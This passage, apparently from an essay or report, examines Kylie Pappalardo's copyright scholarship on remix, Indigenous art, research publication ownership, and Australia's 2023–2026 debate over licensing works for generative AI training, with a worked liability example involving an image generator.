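Pappalardo and Meese conclude that if a use causes no direct economic harm, credits the author and respects the work, a court should award only nominal damages and let the use continue.

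The interviews mainly support the fourth premise. Every creator except one anonymous street artist said that giving and receiving credit was central to their work. A member of a well-known band recalled that its old record label wanted to sue someone for sampling the band's music, which the band thought was crazy. Most interviewees did not mind others making a little money from their work, but they objected to large profits and to businesses that copied whole artworks onto T-shirts.

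Pappalardo and Meese also held group interviews with 16 social media users in Sydney. They too believed in giving credit, but admitted they often forgot or could not work out whom to name. One had made club-night posters from scans of 1980s music magazines and did not know whether to credit the magazine, the person who scanned it or Flickr. Some thought memes needed no credit.

Pappalardo and Meese acknowledge that these interviews largely left out copyright owners. All the creators interviewed reused other people's work, so they had a personal interest in a rule that tolerates reuse. A photographer who never uses anyone else's pictures might feel differently about being asked for permission only after their work has been used.

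Pappalardo and Meese suggest that creative communities could write down what they regard as respectful reuse, as American filmmakers and others have done for fair use. Such codes would have some legal weight, because a court can consider a voluntary industry code when deciding whether it was reasonable not to name an author, according to the Queensland Law Handbook (2026). According to the same guide, authors can consent to infringements of their moral rights, which limits how much these rights can protect an author with little bargaining power.

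### Testing the argument on the choir film

Suppose the filmmaker had released the choir documentary without licences and named every songwriter in the credits, that the clips were substantial enough to infringe, and that no exception applied. The film would not replace the songs, because few people would watch it instead of buying a recording or the sheet music. The credits would satisfy the right of attribution, and a sincere performance by a country choir would be unlikely to damage a songwriter's reputation. So far, the film is the sort of use that Pappalardo and Meese want to protect.

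The $10,000 fee is harder to deal with, because music publishers already license songs to filmmakers and the proposal does not cover uses that clearly threaten an established licensing market. A publisher would claim the unpaid fee as its loss. The filmmaker could reply that the publisher lost nothing, because the filmmaker would never have bought the licence at that price. That is a good answer for this film, but a wealthy studio could not give it, so the outcome would depend on how much the defendant could afford.

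Pappalardo and Meese do not fully resolve this. They define harm as replacing the original work in the market, which favours the filmmaker, but they also say that a loss is easier to identify when copying replaces a paid licence. If courts took the narrower view of harm, some filmmakers who now pay would stop paying, as PwC predicts they would under fair use.

The filmmaker would also still be an infringer. A festival or broadcaster might refuse to show the film without proof of permission, and only a lawsuit could establish that the damages were nominal. Fair use, if it applied, would make the film lawful from the start. Pappalardo and Meese say they do not mean to close off debate about fair use.

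### Indigenous art

Pappalardo and Meese exclude one important kind of harm, the cultural harm that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people can suffer when others misuse their art. None of their interviewees identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander.

Their test would work poorly in these cases. A company might print a sacred design on fabric, credit the artist and reduce no one's sales, but still harm the community whose customs restrict who may use the design. Copyright has a similar gap, because it gives individual authors rights for a limited time, while a community may share responsibility for a design over many generations. In *Bulun Bulun v R & T Textiles* (1998), the Federal Court accepted that an artist owed duties to his clan over a painting that drew on its ritual knowledge, but did not recognise the clan as an owner of the copyright.

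In 2020 Pappalardo and S. Parkin wrote "Protecting Indigenous art and culture: How the law fails to prevent exploitation", which QUT lists among her publications. They argue that the law protects too little, whereas in her work on remixing Pappalardo argues that it protects too much. These positions are compatible if the aim is to prevent real harm, since copying a few seconds of a pop song raises very different concerns from copying a sacred design.

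Many Indigenous creators nevertheless saw wider exceptions as a threat. The signatories of *Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Artists, Musicians, Performers, Filmmakers and Writers Oppose* (2017), an open letter about the Productivity Commission's copyright proposals, said these proposals would make it harder for them to tell Indigenous stories and make a living. Keeping fair use out of Australian law would protect some of their licence income, but it would not give communities the collective rights that copyright lacks.

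### Who should own published research

Academic authors rarely expect to make money from journal articles, and many want them to be read as widely as possible. But they often sign their copyright over to a publisher, which then sells access back to the universities that employ them. In *Managing Ownership of Copyright in Research Publications to Increase the Public Benefits* (2024), Bowrey, Cochrane and colleagues, including Pappalardo, examined how this happens. They studied the policies of six Australian universities and interviewed researchers, managers and librarians at nine.

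They found no single answer to who owns the copyright when a university employee writes an article. In practice, ownership often depends on the publisher's contract. Many journals now send authors to an online portal where they must accept standard terms before publication. Several researchers said they did not read the terms, and others felt they had no choice, because jobs, grants and promotions depend on publishing in prestigious journals.

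Open access does not necessarily solve the problem. Some journals let anyone read an article if the author pays a fee, which librarians put at $200 to US$9,000. Authors can often avoid the fee by putting their own version in a university repository, but some publishers require a delay or permission, and some researchers did not know how to use their repository.

Australian universities also pay a compulsory licence fee to copy articles for students, though they do not need the licence for open access material. In theory, more open access should make the licence cheaper. But the Copyright Tribunal, which set the fee when the universities and the Copyright Agency could not agree, wanted more evidence that academics followed open access policies and that teachers used the open versions.

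Bowrey and colleagues propose that universities divide the copyright before any publisher is involved. The university would keep the rights it needs to share and teach the research, and the academic could still choose a journal. Similarly, some British universities already keep a non-exclusive licence to put the author's accepted version online immediately, for anyone to reuse non-commercially.

This plan is more realistic than telling academics to negotiate. One research manager called the idea that academics could negotiate "a bit … fanciful", although Pappalardo's own 2008 handbook had tried to teach them how. A university has more bargaining power than a single author, but it also has its own interests. The plan works only if leading journals continue to accept articles on these terms.

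Publishers see their control of copyright as useful to the public. Writing about American research in *Public Access, Copyright, and Publications Reporting Federally Funded Research*, their trade association, STM, argues that copyright supports a system in which publishers help readers find articles and protect the integrity of the research. Bowrey and colleagues want universities to depend less on that system, though they do not propose to abolish it. One of their reasons is that publishers also sell the citation data that governments and universities use to judge research.

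### Film, television and recommendations

Pappalardo's 2021–2024 fellowship project was called "Reconceptualising Copyright to Improve Access to Screen Culture". According to her QUT profile, she is interested more broadly in how automation, digital distribution and intellectual property law affect which culture reaches people and how diverse it is.

A film can be legally available on a streaming service and still go unseen because the recommender system, the software that chooses what to show each user, never suggests it. In 2025 Pappalardo and seven colleagues, led by J. Burgess, published an article in the *International Journal of Cultural Studies* on "diversity" as a keyword in the politics of these systems. They treated "diversity" as a term used across several disciplines.

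"Diverse" can mean different things. A software engineer might call a list of recommendations diverse if the films on it differ from one another, while a media regulator might ask how many are Australian, and a film scholar might ask who made them. A list with a comedy, a thriller and a documentary, all from Hollywood, would satisfy the engineer but not the regulator.

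## Generative AI and Australian copyright policy

In April 2024 the Attorney-General's Department chose Pappalardo for the 20-member steering committee of its Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG). Nickels reported her saying that she looked forward to working on "the next big challenge for copyright law and policy – generative AI". She also said the department had brought together a great group to tackle "the tricky questions in this space".

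Generative AI systems produce text, pictures or music in response to a user's instructions. Developers train them on very large collections of existing works, which normally involves copying those works. Pappalardo did not say whether developers should need permission or have to pay for these copies. She has no known detailed position on AI training, though she may have set one out in a little-noticed paper or talk.

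### What CAIRG does

Mark Dreyfus, then Attorney-General, announced CAIRG in December 2023, after a year of copyright roundtables with more than 50 organisations. Its participants include OpenAI, Google, Meta, News Corp Australia, Netflix, Wikimedia Australia and Vision Australia, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG)*. The department consults them while it prepares advice for the government. CAIRG has "no decision-making authority or executive functions", according to the department's *Copyright and AI Reference Group*.

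The steering committee tests ideas and refines questions before the department takes them to the wider group. About half its members represent creators, publishers, broadcasters, film and record companies, or the societies that collect their fees. Others represent technology companies, libraries, schools, business and lawyers. Pappalardo represents ADM+S.

In May 2024 the department sent participants a questionnaire about the use of copyright material in AI systems. Google also briefed them on how developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A second consultation, in September, covered transparency, including whether developers should disclose the works they use.

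CAIRG meets under the Chatham House Rule, so participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The department also keeps written responses anonymous unless respondents agree otherwise. Pappalardo may therefore have given the committee detailed views that the public cannot see.

Her membership does not indicate those views, since the committee includes both Dean Ormston, who runs the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, and Erika Ly of the Tech Council of Australia. Ormston has attacked AI companies' copyright demands in the press, so members can evidently take a public position.

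### The Australian Digital Alliance

A month before her appointment, Pappalardo spoke at a copyright forum run by the Australian Digital Alliance, the copyright users' group whose board she joined in 2020. Much of the forum was about AI, but her panel, with Robyn van Dyk of the Australian War Memorial and Erin Driscoll of the National Film and Sound Archive, discussed copyright reform for cultural institutions and the people who use their collections. One of their subjects was "orphan works", which are works whose copyright owners cannot be identified or found, according to the Australian Digital Alliance. A separate panel, with other speakers, discussed AI and ways for creators to opt out.

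In its programme *Copyright Forum 2024* (2024), the Australian Digital Alliance called for "flexible and fair copyright exceptions" to help innovation, creativity and research. A flexible exception such as fair use could cover some AI training, but the Alliance did not say in the programme that it should. The Alliance described copyright's role in AI as "still emerging".

Any position the Alliance takes on AI is its own, not Pappalardo's. The Alliance and a coalition of libraries and archives share a separate seat on the CAIRG steering committee, held by Sarah Powell.

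### From a refused exception to an opt-out plan

The dispute over AI training intensified in August 2025, when the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, released an interim report. According to the law firm Thomson Geer, the Commission proposed a fair dealing exception for text and data mining, which uses computers to find patterns in large amounts of material and can include AI training. The exception would have let developers train on copyrighted works without permission if their use was fair.

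The government rejected a text and data mining exception on 26 October 2025. In *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said that such an exception would let developers use Australian work "for free and without permission". She was describing the broad exception that some technology companies wanted. The Commission's version was narrower, because a court could still have found a particular use unfair.

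Rowland asked CAIRG to consider licensing instead, along with the copyright status of AI-generated material and a possible small claims forum for cheaper enforcement. The department then consulted on three kinds of licence, which would work roughly as follows for a novelist whose books a developer wants to use. Under voluntary licensing, the developer must get permission and the novelist can refuse. Under collective licensing, a society licenses many writers' books together, and an "extended" version also covers writers who never joined, usually unless they opt out. Under statutory licensing, the law permits the copying, and the novelist is entitled to payment but cannot refuse.

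Prime Minister Anthony Albanese appeared to favour the novelist's right to refuse. In a speech on 15 July 2026, he promised that artists would keep control of their work, including its price, and said "Anything less, is theft". He also announced a mandatory national AI framework and an Office of AI in his department, with legislation to follow in early 2027, according to Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI*. In August, Parliament appointed a joint select committee on AI, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

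On 15 September the independent senator David Pocock tabled screenshots of a confidential government proposal called "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes the proposal's two options. The first would let a developer that had made deals with enough rights companies train on any other Australian material that its owners had not protected. Under the second, developers would sign deals with industry bodies and collecting societies, and these deals would also cover creators who were not members. Both options would require creators to "digitally protect" any work they wanted to keep out of training.

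The shadow attorney-general, Michaelia Cash, called this a text and data mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". The comparison is only partly fair, because developers would have to pay somebody, unlike under the exception that Rowland described. But a developer could still lawfully use an illustrator's drawings without asking if she had no deal and did not know how to opt out. That is difficult to reconcile with Albanese's promise of control. The government replied that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have both control and compensation.

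By November the government had still not released a bill, and accounts of its plans differed. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents creative industries, understood that the government was considering statutory licensing, extended collective licensing and licensing quotas. On 18 November, Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) again described two options. One was the minimum number of deals, but the other was a central fund for creators that AI companies would pay for.

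### What developers and creators want

The developers' best argument is that they cannot negotiate with everyone whose work they want. A company can sign a contract with a large newspaper publisher, but a single web page may also contain a photograph, a poem and readers' comments, each with a different owner. Hamilton Locke reports that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, complains that it cannot efficiently find the many smaller owners and license their work, but has not asked for an exemption from copyright.

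Some evidence for this comes from rights holders. Screenrights (2025), which collects royalties for film and television, surveyed them about licensing their work to AI developers. Of those who might consider it, 82.3 per cent said they could not license directly or were unsure whether they could. Screenrights adds that a voluntary collective licence for films can fail because some owners do nothing. It has an interest in its preferred solution, a collective scheme with legal backing, but the practical problem looks real. If developers could train only on works they had licensed individually, many small creators might earn nothing from AI.

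Developers also say that clearer rules would bring investment. The AIIA (2025), an Australian technology industry association, told CAIRG that copyright law should give both sides certainty and ensure that rights holders are paid fairly. An OpenAI executive reportedly said in September 2026 that the company was not ready to discuss training models in Australia until it could get past the copyright barriers. That month, Anthropic nevertheless reportedly agreed to lease part of a planned $32 billion data centre hub in Queensland, although Information Age expected it to run its models there, not train them, unless the law changed.

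Creators' best argument is that the right to refuse gives them bargaining power. If a developer can lawfully copy a songwriter's work after paying into a fund, it has little reason to offer that songwriter a better price. The News/Media Alliance (2026) and dozens of other rights holders' groups wrote to Albanese in October that the proposals would destroy a growing market for voluntary AI licences. They also called opt-outs, including robots.txt, burdensome or unworkable. Website owners use a robots.txt file to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone. An illustrator can add one to her own site, but not to a fan's site where her drawings also appear.

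Rod Sims, a former head of Australia's competition regulator, rejects the claim that there are too many copyright owners to deal with. He says supermarkets deal with far more suppliers, and that Spotify and Netflix manage to license what they use. This is a strong answer for music, film and news, where companies and collecting societies control large catalogues, but a weaker one for amateur photographs and forum posts, whose owners have no agent and may not know that anyone wants a licence.

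Sims also warns that overseas owners might challenge the plan under the Australian Constitution, which requires federal laws that acquire property to do so "on just terms". The News/Media Alliance letter raises Australia's treaty obligations, including a three-step test for copyright exceptions. An exception must be limited to special cases, not conflict with the normal commercial use of a work, and not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Both objections depend on details the government has not settled, especially how much creators would receive and how easily they could refuse.

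An opt-out could also fail to protect communities that do not own the copyright in their culture. Morrow (2026) warns in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay for the creativity* that much First Nations cultural knowledge falls outside copyright and could go unprotected. If only copyright owners could opt out, a clan might be unable to keep a sacred design out of training data.

Pappalardo's earlier research could support either side. Like the developers, the composer in her interviews had trouble getting a licence. But the composer wanted to use only one poem in one play, while a developer wants millions of works for a commercial product. Her interviewees also cared a great deal about credit, which AI systems do not normally give to the people whose work they were trained on. We cannot tell from these findings which licensing system she would choose.

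### A picture of a protected character

Her negligence theory is more useful for deciding who is responsible when a finished AI system produces an infringing picture. The following example applies the theory but is not Pappalardo's own.

Suppose a children's author has drawn a wombat detective with a distinctive face, hat and coat. A user asks an image generator for the character by name, and the picture closely copies one of the drawings. Copyright protects the drawings but not the idea of a wombat who solves crimes, so a picture of a different-looking wombat detective would not infringe.

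A court would first have to decide who made the copy. If the user did, the user is the primary infringer and the company behind the generator is an intermediary. But the author could argue that the company made the picture, since the user only typed a name. If the court agreed, the company would be the primary infringer, and Pappalardo's framework would not apply. The framework also would not apply if fair dealing covered the picture, for example as a parody, because there would be no infringement to authorise.

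If the user made the copy, the court would ask whether infringement is a natural consequence of offering the generator to the public. The company would compare itself to iiNet and point to the many users who ask for sunsets and office logos. The author would reply that the generator supplied the drawing, whereas iiNet supplied only an internet connection. The answer might depend on whether the court considered every prompt or only those that name a character. Since Pappalardo would presume contribution in doubtful cases, the company would probably have a duty to take care. It would clearly have one if it had advertised the generator as a way to get pictures of famous cartoon characters.

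If the court found no contribution, it would consider whether the company controlled the user. The company can refuse a prompt, but the user can then try another generator. Pappalardo might regard a refusal as hindering the user rather than controlling what the user does, in which case the ability to refuse would not create a duty.

If there is a duty, the court would consider what a reasonable company would have done. The author would have to propose a precaution, such as blocking the character's name or comparing new pictures with her drawings before users see them. Blocking the name would take little effort, but users could easily avoid the block by describing the hat and coat. Blocking every wombat in a hat would catch more copies, but it would also stop people from making their own characters, harming the interests in self-expression and play that Pappalardo wants courts to protect.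 If the author had already sent the company a clear notice with copies of her drawings, the company would find it harder to justify doing nothing.

The author would also have to show that the missing precaution led to the infringement and caused her harm. One picture on a child's birthday card might cost her nothing. But if the user printed it on 5,000 T-shirts, the author could point to lost sales or a lost licence fee. Checking the picture before the user received it might have prevented that loss.

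### Why training is a different question

Whether the developer was allowed to copy the author's drawings to train the generator is a separate question. Developers make those copies before any user types a prompt, so at that stage there is no infringement by a user for them to authorise. A developer that copies the drawings in Australia without a licence or an exception is itself the primary infringer, and taking reasonable care is not a defence. The government is trying to decide whether the law should supply a licence or an exception.

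The place of training also matters, because the Australian Act applies to copying done in Australia. If the developer trained the generator in the United States, American law would govern that copying, and whether fair use covers it is disputed there. The picture of the wombat could still infringe copyright in Australia. An Australian licence for training might not let users copy the character either, unless its terms covered the generator's output.

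Pappalardo's framework could be relevant to AI training if another company helped the developer. The owner of a data centre, for example, might rent computers to a developer that used them to copy books without permission. If the owner supplied only space, power and machines for many kinds of work, it would be much like iiNet. If it also supplied a library of unlicensed books, it would be closer to the university in the *Moorhouse* case, which provided both the photocopiers and the books.
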